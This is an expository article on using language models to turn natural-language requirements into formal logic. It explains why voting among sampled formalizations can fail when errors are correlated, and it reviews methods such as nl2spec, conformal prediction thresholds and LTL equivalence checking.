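# Voting among several language-model formalizations of a natural-language requirement

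## How a requirement becomes a formula, and how formulas are put to a vote

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language, in which every expression has an exact meaning and a computer can draw inferences from it. Engineers want it because the programs that prove things about software and machines work only on formulas, while requirements, the sentences stating what a system must or must not do, are written in English. Translating them by hand takes a person trained in logic. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that reliable tools could open formal verification to people without that training. A large language model translates a requirement in seconds but sometimes gets it wrong. The error is easy to miss because the proof can still succeed while proving something different from what the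 engineer intended.

One remedy is to run the translation several times and compare the results. Programs called solvers can check whether two formulas that look different mean the same thing. Several systems built since 2023 accept a formula only if most of the translations, or in some systems all of them, agree on it. It is still unclear how strongly agreement indicates that a formula is correct, because the translations usually come from the same model, prompt and English sentence.

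### Three kinds of formula

*Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "autoformalization" to 2018, when it meant putting mathematics into a form that a proof-checking program accepts. The term now also covers translation into other formal languages, three of which matter here.

A formula in **linear temporal logic (LTL)** is true or false of a run, which is an infinite sequence of system states, one for each moment. G p means that p holds at every moment, and F p means that p holds now or at some later moment. The formula p U q ("p until q") means that q holds at some moment and that p holds at every moment before then. The weaker formula p W q is also true if q never holds, provided that p holds forever.

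**SMT formulas** are statements about numbers, arrays and truth values, and an SMT solver is a program that decides whether such a formula can be made true. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, give the example of a dialysis machine whose alarm must activate if a bolus (a single large dose of fluid) is running and more than 400 mL has gone in. This requirement becomes the formula (bolus_active and volume > 400) → alarm_active, where the arrow means "implies".

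**Theorem statements** are written for proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean, programs that check mathematicians' claims and proofs. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) used language models to translate competition problems into Isabelle statements. *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows four attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4 to formalize the statement that the product of 0.666… (recurring) and 6 is 4. A correct formalization assumes that x = 2/3 and y = 6 and claims that x · y = 4. Two attempts were correct. The other two replaced the recurring decimal, one with 0.66 and one with 0.6666, which makes the claim false.

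### Sampling

Four attempts at one sentence can differ because a language model writes by lottery. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. As T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token takes nearly all the probability, and repeated runs give nearly the same text. At T = 1, the model samples tokens from its unscaled probabilities, and repeated runs vary more. Each output is then one of several candidate formalizations of the same requirement. Hall and Eiers set T to 1.0 to get alternative formulas and to 0 to get one stable output.

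Voting at temperature 0 would be pointless because all five samples would be the same formula. A higher temperature can produce different formulas, but it doesn't add knowledge. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats a vote over samples as an estimate, from random draws, of the model's distribution of answers. Even a hundred samples can therefore show only which formula the model tends to write, not whether that formula is correct.

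### One requirement, three candidates

Take the requirement "Whenever a fault occurs, the alarm must sound until the operator resets it." Write f for "a fault occurs", a for "the alarm is sounding" and r for "the operator resets the alarm". Here are three plausible candidates:

- G(f → (a U r)). At every moment, if there is a fault, the alarm sounds until a reset, and the reset does come.
- G(f → (a W r)). The same, except that the reset may never come, in which case the alarm sounds forever.
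- f → (a U r). The "always" is missing. Without G, the formula applies only to the very first moment of the run, and a fault at any later moment puts no demand on the alarm.

In a run with a fault at the first moment, an alarm that never stops, and an operator who never arrives, the weak-until formula is true and the strong-until formula is false. The English doesn't settle which formula is right. An alarm manufacturer, who cannot force the operator to appear, probably means the weak version, but a plant manager writing rules for both the alarm and the staff might well mean the strong one.

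If the manufacturer wrote the sentence, the strong-until formula is *too strong*, meaning it forbids something the requirement allows (here, the run with the absent operator). A formula is *too weak* if it allows something the requirement forbids. The candidate without "always" has both defects. It allows the alarm to stay silent when a fault occurs at the tenth moment, and it forbids a run with an absent operator if the fault occurs at the start.

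Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, note that a specification that is too weak lets unsafe implementations pass, and one that is too strong rejects correct ones. They add that which defect matters depends on how the formula is used. A formula that a tool enforces should not be too weak. If an engineer instead assumes the formula holds of somebody else's component, it should not be too strong, or the engineer will count on behaviour that nobody promised.

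### Testing whether two formulas mean the same

Two formulas A and B are equivalent if no situation makes one true and the other false. A solver can check this by testing whether "A and not B" or "B and not A" can be satisfied. If neither can, A and B are equivalent. If either can, the solver returns a situation that satisfies it, called a witness.

Let A be the strong-until formula and B the weak-until formula. "A and not B" is impossible, because every run that satisfies A also satisfies B. "B and not A" is possible, as the run with the absent operator shows. (Programs for LTL check the same two combinations with their own algorithms.) Hall and Eiers also give the solver background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative, so that two formulas that differ only in impossible situations count as equivalent.

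Logical equivalence alone is too loose a test for theorem statements, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. It would equate "4 = 4" with the Pythagorean theorem. Li and colleagues therefore compare assumptions and conclusions separately. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) proposes a relation stricter than logical equivalence but looser than identical wording.

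Comparing the text of formulas is not a reliable way to count votes, because the same meaning can be written in many ways. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), only 34.7% of the model's formulas matched the experts' version exactly, and the mismatches included harmless variants such as "not A, or B" for "A implies B". In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements to six models, five times each, and compared the 450 formulas by their form, ignoring only the choice of letters and redundant parentheses. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model on a single try, at 83%, but its formulas matched each other least often, in 37% of pairs, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. A vote based on form would have split the support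 for its correct answers.

The equivalence test compares formulas only with each other, never with the English, and a better solver would not remove this limitation. Neither of the two questions given to the solver contains the sentence about the alarm, and the solver treats f, a and r as symbols without meaning. Mensfelt and colleagues think that a fully formal check of a formula against natural language is impossible even in principle, because the meaning of natural language is informal.

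### Counting the votes

The test sorts candidates into equivalence classes, each a set of candidates that a solver or prover has shown to mean the same. Here are five invented samples for the alarm:

| Sample | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G(f → (a U r)) | strong until |
| 2 | G(f → (a W r)) | weak until |
| 3 | not F(f and not (a U r)) | strong until |
| 4 | f → (a U r) | first moment only |
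| 5 | G(not f or (a U r)) | strong until |

Samples 1, 3 and 5 are written differently but mean the same thing. The *plurality vote* chooses a candidate from the largest class, so it returns the strong-until formula with three votes of five. Some papers call this a majority vote, but the winner doesn't need a majority; two votes would have been enough if the other three samples had all meant different things. The *unanimity rule* accepts a formalization only if all candidates agree and otherwise gives no answer, as happens here.

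For the alarm manufacturer, the plurality vote picked a formula that is too strong, by three votes to one over the right formula. Acar and Goldweber warn that the largest class is not guaranteed to match what the author intended. The unanimity rule does better on these five samples by returning no formula, but it also returns none whenever four candidates are right and one is wrong.

A unanimous vote can also be wrong. In LTL, "a until r" does not constrain a after r has happened, so every formula in the table allows the alarm to keep ringing after the operator has reset it. Most English readers would take "until" to mean that the ringing stops. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that people read that meaning into the LTL operator as well. If the requirement's author meant that the reset silences the alarm, all five samples are too weak, and a unanimous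 vote for any of them would have selected an incorrect formula.

### Why candidates go wrong

Sometimes a requirement has several readings. Greenman and colleagues asked people to formalize sentences about coloured lights, including one with the phrase "Blue will turn on". The researchers meant that blue is on now or later. Some respondents wrote that blue is off now and comes on later, which is just as reasonable. When samples follow different readings, the disagreement is useful because it shows that someone should ask the requirement's author what was meant. But Hall and Eiers point out that a model may settle on the reading that was most common in its training data, and then the samples agree and the ambiguity stays hidden.

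In other cases the sentence is clear but the model misuses the logic. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements permitted a manual override except under two conditions. The models tended to write "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which is automatically true when either condition holds and so never forbids an override. Only five of the 30 formulas for this requirement were right, and they came from two of the six models. The other four models got all five samples wrong, so voting among their samples could not have produced a correct formula. Elsewhere in the same experiment, 18 formulas lacked a temporal operator and 32 left out part of the requirement.

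People make such errors too. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, 47% of students' translations from English into LTL were wrong in the second survey round, as were 28% of researchers' translations. The most common error was a missing "always". In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the older model GPT-4o translated "unless" as a plain "not" and dropped the implied "until". It formalized 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. Small changes of wording can also change the formula. In *LTLGuard* (2026), "requests are not granted" led to a correct formula and "no request shall be granted" to a different one. Samples drawn from one prompt all start from the same wording of the requirement.

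The remaining cause is a vocabulary that cannot express the requirement. Suppose an engineer gives the model a list of variables in which r means "the alarm is reset", by anyone or anything, and the device also resets itself after ten minutes. No formula over that list can state that the *operator* must reset the alarm, so every candidate will use r and be too weak in the same way. Hall and Eiers put one fixed list of 85 variables into every prompt. Their formulas relate the values of those variables at a single moment, so they could not express the alarm requirement's "until" without extra variables for earlier and later moments. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models invent their own vocabulary, counted 29 badly formulated propositions, and suggest supplying the list in advance. A supplied list would make candidates easier to compare, but it would also give them all the same gaps.

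### Where the idea came from

Voting among a language model's outputs began with final answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, and kept the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a benchmark of grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The researchers hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning converge on one answer while mistakes scatter. If mistakes do scatter, the vote can succeed even when only 30% of samples are right, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Wang and colleagues restricted the method to problems with a fixed set of answers, but said it could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two outputs agree. For formulas, proving equivalence provides that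 measure, and Li and colleagues used it in 2024 to score each candidate theorem statement by the size of its equivalence class. Software engineers had tried something similar decades earlier. Separate teams wrote programs from one specification, and the system took the output on which most of the programs agreed. Algirdas Avižienis described this practice in a 1985 article, "The N-Version Approach to Fault-Tolerant Software", which *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) cites. The approach depends on the teams making different mistakes, an assumption that experimenters later tested.

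## What agreement is worth when errors are shared

### If errors were independent

Suppose a model formalizes a requirement wrongly with probability p, and errors in different samples are independent. Then two samples are both wrong with probability p², and three are all wrong with probability p³. At p = 10%, all three are wrong one time in a thousand, and each additional sample would divide this probability by ten.

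Engineers use this calculation for hardware, whose parts wear out separately. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that it generally doesn't hold for programs that separate teams write from one specification, even if the teams never communicate. Their argument applies to formulas almost unchanged.

### Some requirements are harder than others

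Eckhardt and Lee give each input x its own error probability θ(x), the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. For formalization, x is a requirement and θ(x) is the probability that one sample, from a given model with a given prompt, is wrong. A plain sentence about a temperature limit might have a θ of 1%. In Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment, four of six models got the manual-override requirement wrong in all five samples, so its θ is probably close to 100% for those four.

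For any one requirement, the samples are independent. The model draws each from the same probabilities, and no sample is part of the prompt for the next. If the first is wrong, the second is still wrong with probability θ(x), so both are wrong with probability θ(x)². But an engineer with a pile of requirements doesn't know which of them are hard, and can only work with the average over the pile:

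P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over requirements, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between requirements. The term (E[θ])² is the figure expected under independence. Because a variance is never negative, the true figure is at least that large, and equal only if all the requirements are equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Somebody picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 · 0.4² + 0.5 · 0.6² = 26%. This is higher than the 25% expected from independent coins because the same condition affects both, even though neither coin affects the other.

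The gap here is a single percentage point, but it is proportionally larger when errors are rare and bunched together. In one of their numerical examples, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs, and a majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate about 100-fold. If the programs failed independently, the vote would cut it more than 100,000-fold.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the same result in terms of evidence. Seeing one program fail suggests that the input is hard, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. The probability that the second program fails rises from E[θ] to E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

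Language models do show this pattern. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed logs in which Meta's Llama 3 models attempted each mathematics problem up to 10,000 times. The correlation between two attempts at the same problem was between 0.41 and 0.61, where 0 means all problems are equally hard and 1 means the model solves each problem always or never. In a second log, from a smaller Llama model, they found almost no dependence between attempts once the problem was given (0.0007). These models are old and the answers were not formulas, but the independence within a problem comes from how sampling works, and newer models sample in the same way.

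Formalization tasks also seem to vary in difficulty. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), two agents running on the same model separately formalized documents in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Their first attempts agreed for 33 of 42 documents with one to three constraints, but for only 2 of 13 documents with eight or more. Agreement doesn't prove that the formalizations were correct, and 13 documents is a small sample, but such a large difference would be surprising if all the documents were equally hard.

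### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

Eckhardt and Lee use the term *coincident errors* when several programs fail on the same input, whether their wrong outputs are identical or different. They had life-critical software such as flight control in mind, and assumed that nobody could step in after a disagreement. An engineer checking formulas at a desk can, so if three candidates are wrong in three different ways, the unanimity rule gives no answer and somebody looks at the requirement again. In a *shared error*, the wrong candidates are also equivalent, so the result looks the same as agreement on the right formula.

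Let C(x) be the probability that two wrong candidates for requirement x are equivalent. Two candidates then share an error with probability E[θ²C], which is at most E[θ²], the probability that both are wrong, and may be far less.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, C is at least one third, because two wrong answers coincide a third of the time even if the model picks evenly among the three wrong options. A formula can be wrong in many more ways, such as a missing operator, a wrong threshold or two swapped variables. If mistakes were scattered across all of these, C would be close to zero. If the model gets a requirement right half the time, two samples agree on the right formula with probability 25% and on a wrong one with probability 25% · C. An agreeing pair is then right with probability 1/(1 + C), which is 75% if C is one third and 99% if C is one hundredth. Agreement should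 therefore be much stronger evidence of correctness for formulas than for multiple-choice answers.

How much agreement is worth depends on whether the mistakes scatter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured C for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with their reasoning mode on and off. On multiple-choice questions, C was between 0.59 and 0.77, far above the level expected from guessing evenly among the options. On open-ended mathematics, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.59. Turning on reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons; for the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. So a larger choice of answers helps, but many samples still give the same wrong answer.

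Althoubi compared final answers rather than formulas. A formula has more parts to get wrong than a number, which should lower C. But many samples can make the same single mistake, such as leaving out "always" or choosing the most common reading of an ambiguous sentence. For the requirement that samples get right half the time, two agreeing samples are correct only 67% of the time if C is 0.5.

### A hundred requirements

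An invented example shows how far the independence calculation can mislead. Of 100 requirements, 80 are easy, and a sample has a 1% chance of being wrong on each. The other 20 contain a tempting misreading. On each of these, a sample has a 60% chance of being one particular wrong formula and a 40% chance of being right. The average error rate is 0.8 · 1% + 0.2 · 60% = 12.8%.

| | Independent errors | 80 easy, 20 hard |
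|---|---|---|
| Two samples both wrong | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Three samples all wrong | 0.21% | 4.3% |
| A unanimous triple is wrong | 0.3% | 5.2% |

If errors were independent, three samples would all be wrong with probability 0.128³, or 0.21%. The true probability is 0.8 · 0.01³ + 0.2 · 0.6³ = 4.3%, about twenty times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the hard requirements.

The last row is the one that matters to someone using the unanimity rule, who sees only the triples that agree. All three samples are right with probability 0.8 · 0.99³ + 0.2 · 0.4³ = 78.9%, so wrong triples make up 4.3 / (4.3 + 78.9) = 5.2% of the unanimous ones. Both columns assume the worst case, in which any three wrong samples agree. Agreement still reduces the error rate from 12.8% for a single sample to 5.2%. But an engineer who assumed independent errors would expect about one wrong formula in 300 accepted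 ones and would get about one in 19.

The plurality vote does worse, and extra samples make it worse still:

| Samples per requirement | 1 | 3 | 5 | 21 | 101 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote is wrong | 12.8% | 13.0% | 13.7% | 16.5% | 19.6% | 20% |

A single sample is right on 40% of the hard requirements. With many samples, the wrong formula always wins the vote on these requirements because it gets about 60% of the votes. Unlimited voting therefore lowers overall accuracy by 8 percentage points on the hard requirements, and raises it by only 0.8 points by removing the last errors on the easy ones.

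This is a general result. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as more voters with a common cause of error are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a voter is right less than half the time. Eckhardt and Lee had derived the same limit for programs. They also constructed a case in which seven versions did better than any other number. But they proved that a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single version if θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x, never exceeds one half.

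Voting works better when the wrong formulas differ from each other. If the error rate on the 20 hard requirements stays at 60% but the errors are split equally among three wrong formulas, each wrong formula gets 20% of the samples and the right one gets 40%. With unlimited samples, the plurality vote is then right on all 100 requirements. Under the unanimity rule, 0.6% of unanimous triples are wrong, down from 5.2%. Individual samples are no more accurate, and they are wrong on the same requirements as often as before, but they give the same wrong formula far less often.

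Bay and Yearick observed both effects in 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition problems. The right answer had more than half the votes on only about 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45%, because the wrong answers differed from one another. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. Voting accuracy levelled off after about 64 attempts, because by then the vote had settled on the model's most common answer.

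A better way of choosing among the same responses could correct only some of the majority's errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models with 16 responses to each question. The right answer was among the responses in 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have corrected the other 57%.

The unanimity rule, unlike the plurality vote, can gain from more samples. In the 80/20 example, only 0.17% of unanimous sets of ten are wrong, because ten samples rarely all produce the same wrong formula when each has a 60% chance of doing so. However, the rule answers for only 72% of the requirements with ten samples, compared with 83% with three. The gain also depends on the model not repeating the same misreading too consistently. If the 20 hard requirements are replaced with 12 that the model always gets wrong in the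 same way and 8 that it always gets right, the average error is still 12.8%, but 12.3% of unanimous triples and 13.0% of unanimous sets of ten are wrong. Unanimity is then almost worthless as evidence that a formula is correct, and there is no way to detect this from the samples.

### Adding a second model

If one model keeps making the same mistake, the obvious thing to try is another model. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs that teams develop by different methods. For models A and B, each with its own error probability on every requirement, the formula becomes:

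P(both wrong) = E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, replaces the variance. It is positive if requirements that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Two different models can therefore both be wrong less often than they would be if their errors were independent, but two samples from one model cannot.

Suppose B, like A, has 80 easy requirements and 20 hard ones, with the same error rates. The result depends on how many of the hard ones are the same:

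| Requirements hard for both models | One sample from each: both wrong |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 0.25% |

Chance would produce an overlap of four, which gives exactly the figure for independence. With an overlap of 20, the second model adds nothing.

Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also caution that if B is much weaker than A, a program from A and one from B may fail together more often than two programs from A would. No one can calculate the covariance from the formulas alone, because working out θ requires reference formalizations. The existing measurements are discouraging, though they come from other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *N-Version Programming with Coding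 Agents* (2026), programs by different agents failed on the same inputs.

### What candidates have in common

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, added influences that affect several development teams at once, such as the wording of the specification or a later clarification of it. They proved that if two teams work in the same way, replacing a shared random influence with a separate draw for each team from the same distribution never raises the average probability that both fail.

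Prompt wording, for example, can cause shared errors. Suppose one phrasing produces a wrong formula 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. An engineer who picks one phrasing at random and uses it for two samples gets two wrong formulas with probability 0.5 · 0.9² + 0.5 · 0.1² = 41%. Picking a phrasing separately for each sample lowers this to 25%, although each sample is still wrong half the time.

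Candidates for the same requirement may share at least four causes of error, and a second model removes only part of one of them.

- *Training data.* A second model has learned different habits, and may not drop the same "always". But developers train their models on much of the same public text, so some misunderstandings will be common to both. Salako and Strigini make the same point about people: programmers from similar schools, using the same reference books, have the same blind spots even if they never meet.
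- *The prompt.* Its instructions and worked examples push every candidate in the same direction, whichever model receives them. Removing this cause takes a different prompt, and even that may not help much. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried giving each voter a different strategy for solving competition mathematics problems, in the hope of making their errors less alike, and reports that the idea failed.
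- *The variable list.* A gap in a fixed list, such as the missing operator in the alarm example, limits a second model in the same way as the first. Only a person, or a program, that revises the list can remove it.
- *The source text.* An ambiguous or contradictory sentence is the same sentence for every model.

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, found the last cause the hardest to remove when testing a system that compares separately written formalizations of a request. One request described a gift card with a maximum balance of $500 and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The program had to report an error "for a load that would take it over" the maximum. Read literally, this rule counts the load but not the bonus, so a load of $495.01 onto an empty card must go through. The bonus then pushes the balance over $500, so the rules contradict each other. Shashank used this literal reading as the reference.

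Two formalizers, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus and unable to see each other's work, counted the bonus and rejected the load. Programs that three different Claude models wrote from the same request did the same. An earlier step of the system had flagged the phrase as ambiguous, so the rule about the maximum stayed open as a question for the requester. The answer also determines whether the program must accept the $495.01 load, but the rule about loads was not flagged. Because the formalizers agreed on that rule, the system certified that all three programs obeyed it, although all three broke it according to the reference. Counting the bonus is a sensible reading, and perhaps the one most shopkeepers would want, but the choice was the requester's, and the system made it for the rule about loads without an answer.

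Disagreement is more dependable evidence than agreement. If a requirement has one meaning, two formulas that are not equivalent can't both be right, however similar the formalizers that produced them. In Shashank's tests on hardware designs, all 45 disagreements between formalizers involved a real error. Two of the 11 agreements were also wrong, both because of the same ambiguous sentence.

For the gift card, Shashank therefore created a disagreement on purpose. An additional formalizer was instructed to use the reading of the ambiguous phrase that no other formalizer had used, and every requirement whose result changed went back to the author as a question. Across all ten programming tasks, this step removed all three false certificates, but it also held back 12 of the 87 correct ones until the author had answered.

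## Temporal logic: counting samples, then calibrating the count

An engineer can't tell from the samples alone how often a model repeats the same mistake, but can measure it on requirements whose correct formulas are known. An early system for translating English into LTL counted votes and showed the count to the user. Two later ones use labelled examples to work out how high the count must be before a formula can pass.

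### nl2spec: votes on fragments

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) takes votes on pieces of a formula. Its prompt contains two worked examples, each with a sentence, an explanation, a dictionary that pairs phrases with pieces of formula, and the finished formula. The model produces the last three for a new sentence. For example, if the sentence says that two grants "do not hold at the same time", the dictionary pairs that phrase with not (g0 and g1), and the finished formula contains this piece.

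The tool runs the prompt several times. Each run counts as a vote for the piece it matched to each phrase, and the votes determine each pair's confidence score. The user sees the top-scoring piece for each phrase, with the alternatives in a drop-down menu, and can correct, delete or add pairs. The tool puts the resulting pairs into the next prompt as given translations, and the model writes a new formula. This repeats until the user approves.

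For example, the model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a and b). This is too strong, because it forbids any moment at which a is false. The user changed the translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b", and the next formula was right.

For a test, five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult for a language model. A formula counted as correct only if it had the meaning the sentence's writer intended. With Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, the tool translated 16 sentences correctly without editing and 31 after at most three rounds of editing. With GPT-3.5-turbo, editing raised the number from 12 to 21. The five sentences that Cosler and colleagues could not fix with Codex include "Once a happened, b won't happen again" and "a holds in every fifth step".

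The researchers made the edits knowing which formula the writer wanted. The 31 successes therefore show that someone who sees an error can usually repair it, but a user must first notice the error. At least nine of the 36 sentences were also ambiguous. One said that b "must hold in the next two steps". Its writer meant that b holds now or at the next moment, while the model wrote that b holds exactly two moments later. (ARTEMIS, presented at the ICSE conference in 2026, spares users the formulas and lets them choose among candidates by judging example runs.)

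The confidence scores were crude. The test used three runs at a temperature of 0.2, so a piece could get only one, two or three votes, and the low temperature made the runs similar. Cosler and colleagues did not report how often a piece with all three votes was right, so a user could not tell how much to trust a full score.

### ConformalNL2LTL: a threshold from labelled examples

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, supply that missing measurement. They use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Their system translates instructions for robots. "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes F(p_red_box and F(storage and pd)), where p_red_box means that the robot picks up the red box and pd that it puts down what it is carrying. The system builds the formula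 one symbol at a time:

1. It gives GPT-4o the instruction, the rules for naming propositions (the basic facts that a formula refers to) and the formula so far, and asks for the next symbol.
2. It repeats the question ten times, discards replies that break the rules, and merges names with nearly the same meaning. Each remaining reply gets a score, which is its share of the valid replies.
3. It keeps the replies whose score reaches a threshold. If only one survives, that symbol joins the formula.
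4. If several survive, it puts the same question to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps only the replies that survive with both models. If one is left, that symbol joins the formula.
5. If several are left, the user chooses. If the right symbol is not among them, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.
6. It goes back to the first step, until the reply is a mark that ends the formula.

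In one worked example, a question gets five replies. Two are "red box", one is "red package", one is "green bottle", and one is invalid because it breaks the naming rules. The system merges "red package" with "red box", so "red box" scores 75% of the four valid replies and "green bottle" scores 25%. Whether the system keeps "green bottle" depends on the threshold.

To set the threshold, the researchers took 200 instructions with known formulas. For each one, the system goes through the correct formula symbol by symbol and records the share of replies that the correct symbol received from each model. The lowest of these shares is the instruction's weakest point. The system then ranks the 200 weakest points from highest to lowest. With D labelled instructions and a tolerated failure rate of α, the threshold is the value in this place, rounded up to a whole number:

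(D + 1) · (1 − α)

For a 95% success rate, this is 201 · 0.95 = 190.95, so the threshold is the 191st value.

Suppose a new instruction comes from the same source as the other 200. Its weakest point is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so it reaches the threshold with probability at least 191/201, just over 95%. When it does, the correct symbol remains a candidate at every step with both models, either as the only one left or as one of the options the user sees. The finished formula is therefore right with probability at least 95%.

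This guarantee holds only if the new and labelled instructions are random draws from the same distribution and the user picks the right symbol whenever it is offered. The guarantee covers the average over all instructions, so some kinds of instruction could fail far more than 5% of the time.

### Why the samples need not be independent

This argument allows for correlated errors because it never multiplies one sample's error probability by another's. The ten replies may share a model, a prompt and an ambiguous sentence. Suppose nine of the ten make the same mistake on some kind of instruction. If that kind is common enough among the labelled instructions, their weakest points of 10% lower the threshold to 10%. More wrong replies then survive alongside the right one, and the system asks the user for help more often.

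This works only if the model sometimes gives the right answer. If the correct symbol gets no replies at some step in ten or more of the 200 labelled instructions, the 191st value is zero. Every possible reply is then kept, and the guarantee holds only because the user has to find the right symbol among all of them. At a target of 99%, two such instructions are enough to cause this.

The researchers tested the method on instructions for fetching and delivering things, in ten rounds with 200 instructions for calibration and 20 for testing:

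| Target | Right, two models | Formulas needing the user, two models | Right, GPT-4o only | Formulas needing the user, GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

The small shortfalls could be due to chance, given the size of the test. The second model barely changed accuracy because the threshold already determines it, but it reduced the share of formulas that led to questions from more than a third to 4% at the strictest target. Most of the wrong replies that remained with GPT-4o did not remain with DeepSeek-V3.

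As a baseline, Sundarsingh and colleagues also took GPT-4o's most common reply at each step, with no threshold and no help. This plain vote got 87.4% of 182 instructions right, and nl2spec without a user's edits got 73.2%. At the 95% target, the full system reached 94.4% without asking the user anything. If the two sets of test instructions were equally hard, the improvement over the plain vote came from the second model, which settled the steps where GPT-4o's replies were split.

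The method needs 200 instructions with correct formulas, and many queries. The red-box formula has twelve symbols, counting brackets and the end mark, and GPT-4o is queried ten times for each symbol, or 120 times in all. With GPT-4o alone and a 95% target, cutting the replies per symbol from ten to five raised the share of formulas needing the user's help from 30% to 58%.

The guarantee fails when the tasks change. The researchers kept the threshold from the delivery instructions and tested the system on other robot tasks: sending messages, interacting with people and exploring. At accuracy targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, the system got 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% of formulas right, and it asked the user about only 3.5%, 4% and 6%.

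A company that calibrates on one product's requirements and then moves on to the next product could be in the same position. The same can happen when the user changes. One test instruction tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a street "while delivering" a pass. It is unclear whether the delivery must wait until the robot has reached the street. The researchers chose one reading for their reference formula, and they warn that a user who reads such sentences differently may get translations that are less accurate than the target.

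### Deciding whether two LTL formulas are equivalent

ConformalNL2LTL votes on single symbols, so it never has to compare two finished formulas. Voting among complete candidates requires testing whether LTL formulas are equivalent, and a program cannot do this by checking runs one by one, because runs are infinite. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) uses Spot, a program that translates formulas into Büchi automata.

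A Büchi automaton is a finite diagram of states and arrows in which some states count as accepting. At each moment of a run, it follows an arrow that fits what is true then. It accepts the run if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. To check whether formulas A and B are equivalent, Spot builds one automaton for "A and not B" and another for "B and not A", and checks that neither accepts any run.

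An emptiness check tests whether an automaton accepts nothing by searching for a path from the start to an accepting state and a loop from that state back to itself. If the search finds both, the two together describe the witness. For the strong and weak "until" of the alarm example, the loop is a single moment, repeated forever, in which the alarm sounds and nobody resets it.

The automaton can have exponentially more states than the formula has symbols. The equivalence problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, but this rarely matters for a formula that expresses one sentence. Quansah and Bonnah used Spot to check 15 million formulas for equivalence when they tested a converter between LTL and a stylized form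 of English.

A more common obstacle is that candidates use different names for the same proposition. If one candidate calls the alarm a and another calls it p, Spot treats these as unrelated facts and finds the formulas different. Renaming the letters until the formulas match can equate formulas with different meanings. For example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant" is G(r → F g), "every grant is eventually followed by a request" is G(g → F r), and swapping the letters turns one into the other. Someone has to match the propositions by what they stand for before Spot compares the formulas.

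Sometimes no one-to-one match exists. Newcomb and Ochoa found that models combined several conditions into one proposition, or used separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" instead of negating the first. A solver treats these two as independent unless someone adds the background fact that they are opposites.
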